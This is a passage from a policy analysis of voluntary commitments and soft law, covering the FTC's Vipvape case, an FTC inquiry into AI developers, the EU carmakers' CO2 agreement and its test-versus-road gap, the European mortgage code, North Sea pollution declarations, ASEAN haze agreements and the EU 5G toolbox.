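The FTC has used this power to protect a voluntary scheme set up by a regional body much like ASEAN. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 economies, seven of which are ASEAN members. Its Cross-Border Privacy Rules let companies obtain a certificate that they handle personal data according to nine principles, such as limiting what they collect and keeping it secure. An outside body recognised by APEC reviews each company, and companies must reapply every year. A public website lists those that have passed.

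Very Incognito Technologies, an American maker of hand-held vaporizers, said on its website that it took part in the APEC Cross-Border Privacy Rules scheme. FTC's *Very Incognito Technologies, Inc., Doing Business as Vipvape* (2016) alleges that the company had neither obtained nor applied for a certificate. The company agreed to settle in May 2016. Hunton's *FTC Announces First APEC Cross-Border Privacy Rules Enforcement Action* (2016) describes the case as the agency's first about these rules.

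The settlement bars Vipvape from making false claims about any privacy or security programme run by a government, an industry group or a standards body. The order lasts 20 years, and the company must report to the FTC on how it complies. It did not have to pay a fine, and could face penalties of up to $16,000 per violation only if it later broke the order (FTC, 2016).

An order to stop might do little to deter another maker from copying Vipvape. If that is the worst result of a first offence, a false claim may be profitable even for a company that gets caught. The order does more to deter a second offence, and lawyers' fees and bad press can also hurt a company.

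The case made only the claim enforceable, not the privacy rules. The FTC did not accuse Vipvape of mishandling data, and a company with worse privacy practices that never mentioned APEC would not have faced this charge. Still, the FTC punished Vipvape when APEC could not, using a national law unrelated to APEC. National authorities in Southeast Asia could protect an AI certificate from false claims in the same way where their consumer laws cover such claims, as Singapore's does.

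Vipvape was also easy to catch because anyone could check whether its name was on the list. A company that falsely claimed to use an accredited AI tester would be nearly as easy to expose. A claim like "We tested our chatbot thoroughly" is much harder to disprove, especially when the company keeps the results confidential.

### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry it opened in the summer of 2026 (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

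Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Together, these would let investigators compare what the companies told the public with what they knew and did. On the day the FTC sent the demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

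On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Design changes would constrain an advanced product, but so far Anthropic has only raised them as a possibility, and the FTC has not announced that either company broke the law.

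The inquiry concerns more than voluntary promises, because the FTC can also act against unfair practices, even by a company that has promised nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that greater benefits do not outweigh. If the FTC eventually forces a change on these grounds, the cause will be binding law rather than the companies' safety commitments.

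### Why firms may promise less

Penalties for false claims can discourage companies from making precise claims, because a company can avoid the penalty by saying something vague or nothing at all. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $1 million by promising that "outside experts attack every model before release", but has a 5% chance of breaking the promise and facing a case costing $30 million. The expected cost is $1.5 million, which is more than the promise would earn. The vaguer "we work with outside experts on safety" might earn only $600,000, but it is the better choice because almost nothing could prove it false.

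Larger penalties for false claims make honest companies more careful about what they say, but may not make them more careful about what they release. A developer that stopped saying it tests every model might still test them all, but customers would no longer know that, and managers could skip a test before a rushed launch without contradicting anything the company had said.

This is hard to observe, because companies rarely announce the promises they decided not to make, but cautious wording is common. The terms of use for the chatbot Kris, which Singapore Airlines (2025) updated eight months before IMDA introduced the card, say the airline cannot guarantee that Kris's information is accurate, complete or up to date. The warning is honest and useful to passengers, but it also leaves the airline with very little to be held to. xAI likewise left itself with less to be held to when it changed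 its promise to notify law enforcement to "may notify". Nobody outside xAI can tell whether legal risk was the reason.

A company can also withdraw a promise openly. Deception law mainly penalizes companies whose actions don't match their statements, and a company can fix a mismatch by changing either one. For example, if it tells customers that it will no longer pause development, it generally isn't deceiving anyone by continuing.

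A large customer, such as a bank buying a chatbot, can insist on a specific test result in the contract and sue if it turns out to be false. Ordinary users have no such bargaining power, so they depend more on what companies choose to publish.

IMDA asks for concrete statements, which makes it harder for a company to fill a card with reassuring phrases, but the company can still choose not to publish one. In September 2026 a member of Singapore's parliament, Cassandra Lee, asked whether the government was considering compulsory disclosure for sensitive uses of AI, such as those involving healthcare or children. MDDI (2026) replied that it would consider how organisations deploy the technology, what harm might result and how well existing measures work, but it did not commit to a rule.

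## Promises made to avoid a law

A government can sometimes change what companies do merely by considering a law, a kind of pressure economists call a legislative threat. Companies that expect the law may offer a promise instead, because a promise usually costs less and lets them decide how to keep it.

### What a threat is worth

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, treat such a promise as a bargain between a regulator and a polluting firm. In the simplest form of their model, the firm accepts a voluntary measure only if

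V ≤ p × L

V is what the promise costs the firm, L is what the law would cost it, and p is the chance that the law passes if the firm promises nothing.

Suppose the law would cost the firm €100 million and has a 30% chance of passing. Refusing to promise anything then costs the firm 0.3 × €100 million = €30 million on average, so it will spend at most that much on a promise. If an election cuts the chance to 10%, the limit falls to €10 million, even though the pollution is just as harmful.

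The regulator makes a similar calculation. If the law would cut emissions by 50 tonnes and has a 30% chance of passing, pressing for it cuts 15 tonnes on average. A promise to cut 20 tonnes is better than that, although it is less than half of what the law would achieve. A law that is unlikely to pass can therefore lead to a weak promise that both sides prefer.

The threat of a law also has to last after the firm signs, because signing costs almost nothing and most of the spending comes in later years. If legislators then lose interest and p falls to 0.1, a firm that promised to spend €25 million saves money by breaking its promise. A firm may even gain from a promise it never meant to keep if the promise delays the law. At an interest rate of 5%, a €100 million cost delayed by ten years is equivalent to about €61 million today.

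This version of the model has only one firm. In an industry of ten, each firm would like the other nine to do enough to prevent the law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a shared target or face a tax. They found that some firms would have a reason to take part despite the free riding.

The model also leaves out reputation. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, showed that a firm may make cleaner products to earn its customers' trust, and so might spend more than p × L. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, raised the possibility that a government offers a voluntary agreement because political opposition has made a tax impossible, in which case no threat of a tax backs the agreement.

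### The carmakers' promise

In 1995, the average new car in the EU emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre (g/km). The member governments wanted to cut this to 120 g/km by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament wanted binding limits and objected to any agreement with the industry. In June 1998 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, promised to consider binding legislation if its talks with the carmakers failed.

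The next month the carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that its members, which included BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, would cut their cars' average carbon dioxide emissions by 25%, to 140 g/km, by 2008. The full text is in the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998). ACEA assumed that its promise would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide. The Japanese and Korean associations later accepted the same target for 2009.

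The target was collective, so no company had its own. ACEA's text also barred the Commission's monitoring reports from mentioning individual companies' results. A carmaker that did nothing could rely on the others' improvements, and its customers would not find out from those reports.

ACEA estimated 165–170 g/km for 2003 but insisted that this was not a commitment "of any sort". The Commission nevertheless used the estimate as a checkpoint. In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), it said it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or had made too little progress by 2003, unless the cause was outside the industry's control.

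From 2000, EU law required national governments to supply data on new cars, so the Commission did not have to rely on the industry's own figures. European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gives ACEA's average for each year:

| Period | ACEA average, start to end (g/km) | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 170.4 to 163.7 | 2.2 |
| 2003–2006 | 163.7 to 160.8 | 1.0 |
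| 2006–2008 | 160.8 to 153.3 | 3.8 |

ACEA passed the 2003 checkpoint easily, but the checkpoint was a poor test because the estimate for that year, eight years into a thirteen-year period, was less than half of the total cut. ACEA had expected progress to start slowly and then speed up as new engines and cleaner fuels reached the market. To reach 140 g/km, it needed to cut 4.7 grams a year after 2003, but for the next three years it cut about one gram a year.

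In February 2007 the European Commission announced in *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* that it would propose a law. ACEA finished 2008 about 13 g/km above its target, having made roughly 70% of the promised cut. Correcting for a change in the test would narrow the gap by about 1 g/km. If each of the 11.5 million cars its members sold that year travelled 12,000 km annually, the shortfall added about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

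It is hard to say how much of the 70% came from the promise. The Japanese and Korean carmakers had made promises too, so there was no comparable group without one. Carmakers also had other reasons to make engines more efficient, such as customers who wanted to spend less on fuel. But they were selling more powerful cars, which used up some of the savings. Average engine power rose from 77 to 84 kilowatts between 2002 and 2008.

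The timing fits the model. The average for all new cars fell by only 1.1 grams in 2006, then by 2.6 grams in 2007 and 5.2 grams in 2008, when a law had become much more likely. But fuel prices were high in 2008, a recession began, and France started to charge buyers of high-emission cars. The French average fell by 9.3 grams that year, which suggests national taxes mattered as well.

### The law and its fines

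The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a target of 130 g of CO2 per km for the average new car. Each manufacturer received its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, so it could no longer rely on the industry's average. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the target applied to 65% of a manufacturer's cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015.

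For every car it sold, a manufacturer paid a fine of €5 for the first gram above its target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company that sold a million cars in 2015 and missed its target by 5 grams would have owed €235 million, compared with nothing under the voluntary agreement.

The official average reached 130 g/km in 2013, two years early, and fell to 119.5 by 2015. It fell by almost 5 grams a year from 2007 to 2015, compared with about 2 grams a year from 2000 to 2007. Even so, the EU reached its original goal of 120 g/km five years after 2010, the latest date it had set in 1996.

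### The gap between the laboratory and the road

These averages come from a laboratory test and depend on its procedure. In 1998 ACEA pointed out that a recent change in the procedure had raised official emissions by 9% on average, although cars on the road emitted no more than before.

Carmakers caused a much larger distortion in the opposite direction by finding ways to improve laboratory results that helped less on the road. Automotive World's *Europe's growing fuel economy chasm* cites a figure of 38% from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, for the gap between official and real fuel economy under the old test.

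Suppose a car's official emissions fall from 160 to 130 g/km while the gap between official and on-road emissions grows from 10% to 38%. Its maker can report a cut of almost 19% and avoid a fine, even though the car's on-road emissions have risen from 176 to 179 g/km.

The gap between official emissions and emissions on the road narrowed after the EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017, but then began to grow again. According to Clean Energy Wire (2024), the ICCT found a gap of 8% in 2018. Over the next four years, official emissions fell by 7.3% and emissions on the road by only 2.3%, which implies a gap of about 14% by 2022.

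Plug-in hybrids, which run on both petrol and a battery that drivers can charge, have the largest gap between official and actual emissions. EVMagz reports an average gap of about 400% in 2023, so a hybrid with an official figure of 30 g/km would emit about 150 g/km. The test assumes that drivers charge the battery much more often than they do.

Carmakers had a stronger reason to reduce the official figure, by whatever means, under the law than under the promise. A binding AI test could have the same effect. If a law required a chatbot to give safe answers to a fixed set of prompts, a developer could train the model on those prompts and leave it just as unsafe in conversation with customers.

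The EU has at least made the problem easier to see. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a device that records fuel use, and the Commission must check the laboratory figures against these records, the European Environment Agency explains. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports what the Commission found from the devices in cars registered in 2021: petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official figure and diesel cars 18.1% more. Measuring the gap does not close it, and the ICCT has asked the EU to correct manufacturers' official figures when it judges their progress towards their targets.

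### The home loan code

European mortgage lenders made a similar promise about information. Talks between lenders and consumer groups began in 1997 and broke down in early 1999. The consumer groups wanted binding rules, and a British report had found that self-regulation in the UK was not working, partly because the British code did not cover about 40,000 intermediaries (European Voice, 1999). The two sides agreed on the main terms at a meeting in July 2000. Before the meeting, officials had warned that the Commission would start work on a law if the talks failed, and some banks strongly opposed a law (Cordes, 2000).

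Under the *European Agreement on a Voluntary Code of Conduct* of 2001, lenders that joined promised to give customers general information about their loans and a standard sheet about the loan on offer. The sheet had 15 items, including the interest rate, the size of each payment, extra costs and any charge for early repayment. The code did not restrict what lenders could charge or to whom they could lend, and had no penalties.

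In *Pre-contractual information to be given to consumers by lenders offering home loans* (2001), the European Commission asked lenders to comply by 30 September 2002. It promised a public register of members and a review after two years, and said it would consider binding legislation if lenders did not fully comply.

By October 2002, 3,600 lenders had signed the code, but most lenders in Spain, France and the UK had not, according to Agence Europe's *Code of conduct for housing loans in force* (2002). The Commission's review in 2003 found that lenders were not implementing the code satisfactorily. The lenders replied that the review had come too early and used a questionable method.

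The industry's own figures later confirmed that results were uneven. The European Commission's *Impact assessment on specific issues* (2007) reports that almost every lender in some countries followed the code by mid-2005. In France, lenders with 40% of the market had signed the code, and lenders with 30% had put it into practice. No Spanish lender had joined, because the code conflicted with Spanish law. The UK's financial regulator already required a similar sheet, so British lenders outside the code did not necessarily tell their customers less.

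Even if every lender had fully complied, the code would not have achieved its purpose of helping people compare loans. The sheet included an annual percentage rate, a single figure meant to express a loan's cost, but countries calculated it differently. Ireland and Sweden counted only the lender's own charges, while Portugal and the Czech Republic also counted compulsory insurance, so the same loan could look cheaper in Ireland than in Portugal. The code also did not say when lenders had to provide the sheet. In several countries, customers usually received it with a binding offer, by which time many had probably stopped looking at other lenders. In a 2005 survey, 54% of EU citizens said they found it difficult to compare mortgages.

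In July 2005 the European Commission asked the public whether to replace the code with a law (*Mortgage Credit in the EU*, 2005). It did not propose one until 2011, after the financial crisis. By then the case for a law was much broader and included reckless lending and unregulated brokers, though the Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on credit agreements relating to residential property* (2011) also called the code's implementation "inconsistent and sub-optimal".

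The Parliament approved the law in September 2013, and the EU adopted it as a directive in February 2014. The law required lenders to give customers the standard sheet before they signed, as the consumer organisation BEUC noted in *No home run for home loans* (2013). Countries had until March 2016 to apply the directive, fifteen years after the industry signed the code.

### Why one threat was stronger

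In both cases the Commission could propose a law, but only the Parliament and the member governments could pass it. The carmakers knew that the Parliament already wanted limits. They also had a target and a deadline. Governments collected the data, so when ACEA fell behind, it could not plausibly dispute the figures, though it could blame circumstances.

The mortgage lenders faced a vaguer threat. The Commission had promised only to "consider" a law if lenders did not "fully" comply, and had set no numerical measure of compliance. After the unfavourable review of 2003, lenders could argue about the method, and the Commission went on consulting. The threat was enough to bring the lenders to an agreement in 2000, but not to make all of them carry it out.

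The threat to the carmakers would have been more effective with a stricter checkpoint. If the Commission had expected equal progress every year, the 2003 checkpoint would have been about 158 g/km. ACEA would have missed it by 6 g/km, and the Commission could have begun work on a law up to three years earlier.

Without a legislature, ASEAN cannot make a threat of this kind. National governments can, and some in Southeast Asia have drafted AI bills.

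### Whether the promises only delayed the laws

Critics of voluntary agreements can argue that both industries used them to delay regulation. The Parliament called for limits on cars in 1997, but no manufacturer could be fined until 2012. The mortgage code's faults were visible by 2003, and borrowers waited more than a decade for a law. On this view, a firm benefits from making a promise even if it breaks it, because the promise delays the law.

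This argument assumes that a law could have passed sooner. In 1998 the member governments supported an agreement with the carmakers, and the Parliament could not pass a law without the governments' support. If Lyon's explanation applies, the realistic alternative to the promise was several years with neither a promise nor a law. The mortgage law, too, may not have won enough support without the financial crisis.

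Defenders of the voluntary agreements reply that the later laws built on them. The 2009 regulation followed the carmakers' commitments in deciding which reductions to count and took over a working system for collecting data. The mortgage directive made the code's information sheet compulsory.

The reply is fairly convincing for mortgages. Lenders and consumer groups wrote the sheet together, and several years of use exposed its faults. The Commission had a new version tested on consumers in 2009, before it proposed the law. But a form can be tested in less than a decade.

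The reply is much weaker for cars, because the most useful measurements did not depend on the carmakers' promise. A binding EU decision required governments to collect the data, and the laboratory test was already part of EU law. The EU could have introduced the same monitoring without accepting a voluntary target, and could have published each manufacturer's results from the start.

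## Non-binding agreements between governments

Under a non-binding agreement between governments, the companies that would have to change have made no promises themselves, unlike the carmakers and mortgage lenders. Each government must therefore find a way to get its own companies to change.

### From a regional text to a company

Suppose several environment ministers declare that their countries will halve the amount of a pollutant entering a shared sea. The declaration changes what a factory does only if four things happen.

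For a non-binding agreement to change what firms do, it first has to contain a definite commitment, such as halving discharges by 1995. Next, each government has to adopt a national measure, such as a law, a permit condition or money for sewage works. The environment minister who signed the agreement may lose the argument over this measure to a finance or agriculture minister who didn't. An authority then has to apply the measure to particular firms, since a government can pass a law and never enforce it. Finally, the firm has to comply, and it may not if the fine is small or its managers are in another country.

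Governments mostly rely on review to hold one another to promises that carry no penalties. Each country reports what it has done, and the others compare the results. A minister whose country has fallen behind then has to explain why to colleagues and, if the reports are public, to journalists. This puts pressure on the government, but it still has to press AI developers to act.

### Halving North Sea pollution

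By the early 1980s, countries around the North Sea had a binding treaty on pollution from land but had agreed few limits under it. Their ministers met in Bremen in 1984 to speed up this work, and again in London in 1987 and The Hague in 1990. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Ministerial Declarations* (1995) collects the three declarations, none of which is legally binding.

The London declaration set unusually precise targets. Governments promised to cut the phosphorus and nitrogen reaching vulnerable parts of the sea by about 50% between 1985 and 1995. Both nutrients feed algae, and when the algae die, their decay uses up oxygen that fish need. The ministers set a similar target for toxic substances carried by rivers, and agreed to stop ships from burning waste at sea by the end of 1994. In The Hague they changed the deadline for ending waste burning to the end of 1991.

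The political scientist Jon Birger Skjærseth studied these declarations for *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), edited by Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff. He found that they moved governments further and faster than the older treaties had. A natural explanation is that governments accept a demanding target more readily if missing it breaks no law.

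*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) later compared efforts on the North Sea with those on air pollution and fishing subsidies. It confirmed that governments agree on ambitious targets more easily in soft law, but gave more weight to another reason for this, that they have more freedom to choose who takes part and which industries to discuss. Spain and Portugal, for example, belonged to the treaty on pollution from land but have no North Sea coast and did not take part in the conferences, so the ministers didn't need a target that every member of the treaty could accept.

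Skjærseth and his co-authors also found that ambitious declarations put pressure on reluctant governments in later negotiations over binding rules, provided that the public cared about the problem and governments broadly agreed on the risks. The UK is a likely example. It had long defended dumping sewage sludge at sea, but shortly before the 1990 conference it announced that it would stop by the end of 1998, and it did. (An EU law of 1991 set the same deadline.)

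The results for nutrients were mixed. Most North Sea countries had halved their phosphorus discharges by 1995, according to *Eutrophication*, an assessment by OSPAR, the commission that now oversees the treaties on the north-east Atlantic. Some later reached cuts of up to 85%. The countries as a group did much worse on nitrogen. France, for instance, reported a cut of 26% by 1995.

OSPAR's *Towards the 50% reduction target* (2008) found that in 2005, ten years after the deadline, six of the nine reporting countries had met the target for phosphorus. It reports nitrogen cuts "in the order of 50%" in three countries, but a later OSPAR assessment says that only Denmark reached the target and several others came close. Even a numerical target can leave some room for disagreement about whether it was met if the text says "about".

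Much of the phosphorus came from towns and factories, and a government could remove it by improving a limited number of sewage works. OSPAR links the rapid cuts in phosphorus to better wastewater treatment, which most countries introduced in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Most of the remaining nitrogen comes from farming, largely through drains and groundwater. To halve it, a government has to change how thousands of farmers use fertiliser and manure, and farmers are well organised in most of these countries.

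### What the declarations caused

Denmark's success on nitrogen is weaker evidence that the declaration worked than it seems. In 1987, months before the London conference, the Danish parliament had adopted its own plan to halve nitrogen pollution, so Denmark may have supported the target because it already intended to meet it. The phosphorus cuts raise a similar doubt, because a sewage works that opened in 1988 was probably planned before the ministers met.

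Binding law also helped reduce nutrient pollution. In 1991 the EU passed laws on urban sewage and on nitrogen from farms. In the North Sea Conference's *Ministerial Declaration Of The Fourth International Conference*, ministers welcomed progress in turning their earlier political initiatives into "compulsory provisions of international and European Union law". The sewage law's first deadline for removing nutrients was the end of 1998, so it can't fully explain phosphorus cuts that countries had made by 1995, though some towns may have built treatment plants early because they knew the deadline was coming.

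When international agreements overlap, researchers can credit the wrong one for a result. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* used difference-in-differences to separate the effects of a United Nations agreement on air pollution, the Sofia Protocol, from those of an EU directive. The protocol seemed to reduce emissions, but the reduction came from the directive, which covered some of the same countries. The study suggests that the directive worked better because the EU can enforce its rules. It calls the protocol "soft" because its enforcement is weak, although the protocol is a treaty.

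*Implementation of international environmental commitments* compares the North Sea with the Baltic, and its conclusions are also cautious. Governments in both regions adopted many measures, but there was less evidence that these changed what polluters did, and too little to rank the two regions by the effect on the sea itself. The study lists as an open question how much of each country's behaviour the international agreements caused.

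The most defensible reading is that the declarations set targets that the treaties had not, and set them sooner, and binding rules then helped to carry them out. Skjærseth and his co-authors similarly find that hard law is usually implemented better, partly because governments prepare it more thoroughly and it tends to come with closer checking. But they add that governments can build equally intrusive checks into soft law. The North Sea governments did some of this by publishing reports for their conferences, including the *Progress Report* (2002).

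### Smoke from forest fires in Southeast Asia

In Indonesia, plantation companies and small farmers often clear land by burning it, because fire is cheaper than machinery. Many of the fires are on drained peat, which can smoulder for weeks, and the wind carries the smoke to Singapore and Malaysia. Indonesia would bear most of the cost of stopping the fires, although its own people breathe the worst of the smoke.

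ASEAN's first agreements on haze were non-binding. Its members agreed to a plan on cross-border pollution in 1995 and a Regional Haze Action Plan in December 1997, after some of the worst fires on record. Under the second plan, each government was expected to write a national plan, monitor fires and improve firefighting. In 1999, environment ministers endorsed a policy of no burning on plantations. None of these texts set a limit on fires or smoke that a government could visibly exceed.

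In 2002 the members signed the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution, a treaty that obliges them to prevent and monitor haze and to pass the laws this requires. RSIS (2015), a school of international studies in Singapore, explains that a government where haze originates must also respond promptly when an affected country asks for information. But the treaty contains no sanctions. Governments settle disputes by consultation or negotiation, and foreign firefighters may enter a country only with its consent.

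The treaty took effect in November 2003 for the countries that had ratified it. For most of the twelve years after the signing, it bound almost all the other members but not Indonesia, which had most of the fires. Indonesia's parliament approved the treaty in September 2014, and Indonesia was the last of the ten members at the time to join.

The next year, fires burned about 2.6 million hectares in Indonesia and cost its economy about $16 billion, according to the World Bank. Blaming the treaty for not preventing them would be unfair, since they came within months of Indonesia's joining and during a severe drought. But Indonesia already had national laws against burning, so joining gave local officials little new to use against plantations.

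Indonesia created an agency to restore its peatlands in January 2016. Fires burned much less land over the next three years, but those years were also wetter. About 1.6 million hectares burned in 2019, a dry year. The treaty was formally binding but had only a weak effect. On the three scales of legalization, it is high on obligation, fairly low on precision and close to zero on delegation.

The governments' review of one another broke down over data. *To end the haze problem, both penalties and cooperation are needed*, from the Singapore think tank SIIA, reports that environment ministers disagreed at a 2013 meeting about releasing maps that could identify those responsible for the fires. Satellites can show where a fire is, but connecting it to a company requires a map of who controls the land. Each government had a reason to protect somebody, and several ministers pointed out that some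 of the companies had their headquarters in Singapore or Malaysia.

### Singapore's law against companies abroad

Singapore then tried to hold the companies liable directly through its Transboundary Haze Pollution Act 2014, which took effect that September. A company commits an offence if its conduct causes or contributes to haze in Singapore, even if all of that conduct took place abroad. According to UNEP's summary of the law, *Transboundary Haze Pollution Act 2014* (2014), the Act also covers companies that take part in managing the polluter, and people harmed by the haze can sue.

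Proving from Singapore who lit a fire in Sumatra would be very hard, so the law relies on presumptions. Broadly, if satellite images and weather data connect the haze to a fire on certain land, the court presumes that the company controlling that land is responsible unless it proves otherwise. Lye's *Country Report* says the law aims to stop, or at least discourage, companies from burning forest to make way for oil palm and pulpwood.

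The fine is up to S$100,000 for each day of haze, with a ceiling of S$2 million. A company fined the daily maximum reaches the ceiling after 20 days, so a fire that causes two months of haze costs it no more in fines than one that causes three weeks. Burning could still be cheaper for a large plantation owner, though lawsuits could add to the cost.

Singapore first used the law in response to the 2015 fires. It ordered six suppliers of Asia Pulp and Paper, a large Indonesian group, to explain what they were doing to prevent fires on their land, as South China Morning Post's *'On moral high ground'* reports. It also told the suppliers it had the right to take their directors to court, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Singapore aims to prosecute Indonesian polluters under Haze Law*. The Indonesian government objected strongly.

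In the law's first ten years, Singapore convicted no companies under it. Most of the evidence and most of the directors are in Indonesia, and Singapore cannot send its officers there. MAJU, a Singaporean policy research group, notes that other countries would probably regard such enforcement as a violation of Indonesia's rights. RSIS argued in 2015 that the treaty would help because Indonesia would have to share relevant information once a prosecution began, but there has been no prosecution to test this.

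Buyers acted faster than the courts. In October 2015, the Singapore Environment Council suspended the environmental label of Asia Pulp and Paper's local distributor, and several supermarket chains stopped selling the group's paper products. Singapore had already sent the group a formal demand for information, which may have influenced the supermarkets. A small country's law can have some effect without a conviction if it draws attention to a company that sells goods there. A plantation owner with no sales, property or directors in Singapore has much less to lose.

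### The EU's toolbox for 5G networks

In January 2020, the EU's member states, working with the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a toolbox of eight strategic and eleven technical measures for protecting 5G mobile networks. The measures include tightening control over who can enter network sites and using more than one supplier.

The toolbox's most disputed recommendation is that governments assess how risky each equipment supplier is, including whether a foreign state could interfere with it, and then restrict high-risk suppliers or exclude them from the most sensitive parts of a network. The toolbox named no company, but the dispute was about the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE.

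An official progress report in June 2023, almost three and a half years after the regional text, found that 24 of the 27 member states (89%) had implemented it by passing laws that let authorities restrict suppliers, or were preparing such laws. Only 10 (37%) had imposed restrictions on firms, and three more were working on them.

A government can pass such a law with few consequences, but once it uses the law, its telecom companies have to replace working equipment, and China may retaliate against its exporters. Germany waited until July 2024 to agree with its operators that they would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. The operators have until the end of 2029 to replace the software that manages the rest of the network, and they can keep Chinese antennas.

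The restrictions constrained operators, who had to buy different equipment. But the toolbox may not have caused all ten. The United States had been pressing European governments to exclude Huawei since at least 2018. Sweden, one of the first countries to ban the company from 5G, used a law that took effect four weeks before the EU published the toolbox. The toolbox probably helped most in undecided countries, by giving ministers a common European text to cite when China or their own operators complained.

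Operators have also contested who should pay. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that a Copenhagen court ordered Denmark to compensate TDC NET, an operator that had used Huawei equipment since 2011. The court held that the removal of the equipment went beyond ordinary regulation. If other courts agree, following the toolbox will cost governments more, but operators will have less reason to resist.

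### The proposal to make restrictions compulsory

On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act. The draft would make one of the toolbox's main recommendations mandatory, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026). It would also extend the approach beyond telecoms to the EU's 18 critical sectors, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*.

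Under the original draft, the Commission or at least three member states could ask for an EU-wide assessment of the risks in a supply chain. The Commission could then designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers controlled from that country as high-risk. Those suppliers would lose access to EU funding, public contracts and the committees that write technical standards. Mobile operators would have 36 months after the list of high-risk suppliers was published to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks.

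Governments accepted the proposal's general aim but objected to its mechanism. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) records that several formally reserved their position on how the EU would identify high-risk suppliers. Several also asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal had a proper legal basis. The Commission had based it on the EU's power to regulate the single market, but national security is a matter for each country. The law firm Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) notes that an adviser to the EU's highest court had recently taken a similar view of national powers in the *Elisa Eesti* case.

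Tar (2026) reports in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* that by July many governments wanted more control over decisions about suppliers, countries and emergency measures. In *Protecting the ICT supply chain*, the consultancy Access Partnership raised the problem that the draft identified suppliers by their location, owners and control, not by specific weaknesses in their security. A supplier could therefore do little to get off the list by improving its products.

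*Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily, reports that the heads of 17 European telecom operators warned that removing equipment could disrupt service and use up money they needed for new networks. The newspaper is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the operators would have to pay for much of the work.

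In late November, governments reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) says Huawei could still face restrictions under the revised approach. On 3 December, Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026) reported that regulators would assess individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the decision.

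The Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a text before the proposal becomes law. Even if the EU published a list of suppliers in January 2027, operators would have until January 2030 to comply, ten years after the toolbox. An EU-wide designation might have protected individual governments from retaliation, since China would have had to punish all 27 at once. This evidently did not reassure the governments, and the fear of retaliation that had kept many of them from using the toolbox also weakened the proposal meant to replace it.

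The EU still uses soft law. The European Commission's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* announces a second set of recommendations, which covers technology supply chains in general. Member states and EU bodies will review the recommendations after a year.

### Precision, review, ministers and costs

| | North Sea declarations | ASEAN haze agreements | EU 5G toolbox |
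|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Percentage cut, starting year and deadline | General duties, no limit on fires or smoke | Detailed measures, but each government decides which suppliers are high-risk |
| Published review | Progress reports with results by country | Ministers disagreed about publishing maps | Progress reports that count countries |
| Ministers' involvement | Ministers negotiated and signed the targets | Ministers met regularly but decided by consensus | Mostly officials and national agencies |
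| Who bears the cost | Towns and factories for phosphorus, farmers for nitrogen | Plantations and small farmers, mostly in Indonesia | A few telecom operators in each country |
| Result | Six of nine countries met the phosphorus target by 2005, one to three the nitrogen target | Severe fires in 2015, after the treaty had bound all ten members | 10 of 27 countries had restricted suppliers by June 2023 |

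Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these features by comparing the columns. Two comparisons, each within a single case, are more informative. In Southeast Asia, governments replaced a non-binding plan with a binding treaty but left the duties vague and the enforcement weak, and severe fires continued. In the North Sea, the same ministers set the same target and deadline for phosphorus and nitrogen and reviewed both in the same way, but they did far better on phosphorus, most likely because sewage works were easier to change than farms.

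Soltvedt (2017) found something similar when studying how Norway carried out recommendations from the Arctic Council, a forum of northern governments. Precise wording and monitoring made some difference, but the most important condition was that the problem was not politically difficult. A precise target and a public review can show that a government is behind, but they may not be enough to make it confront a powerful industry.

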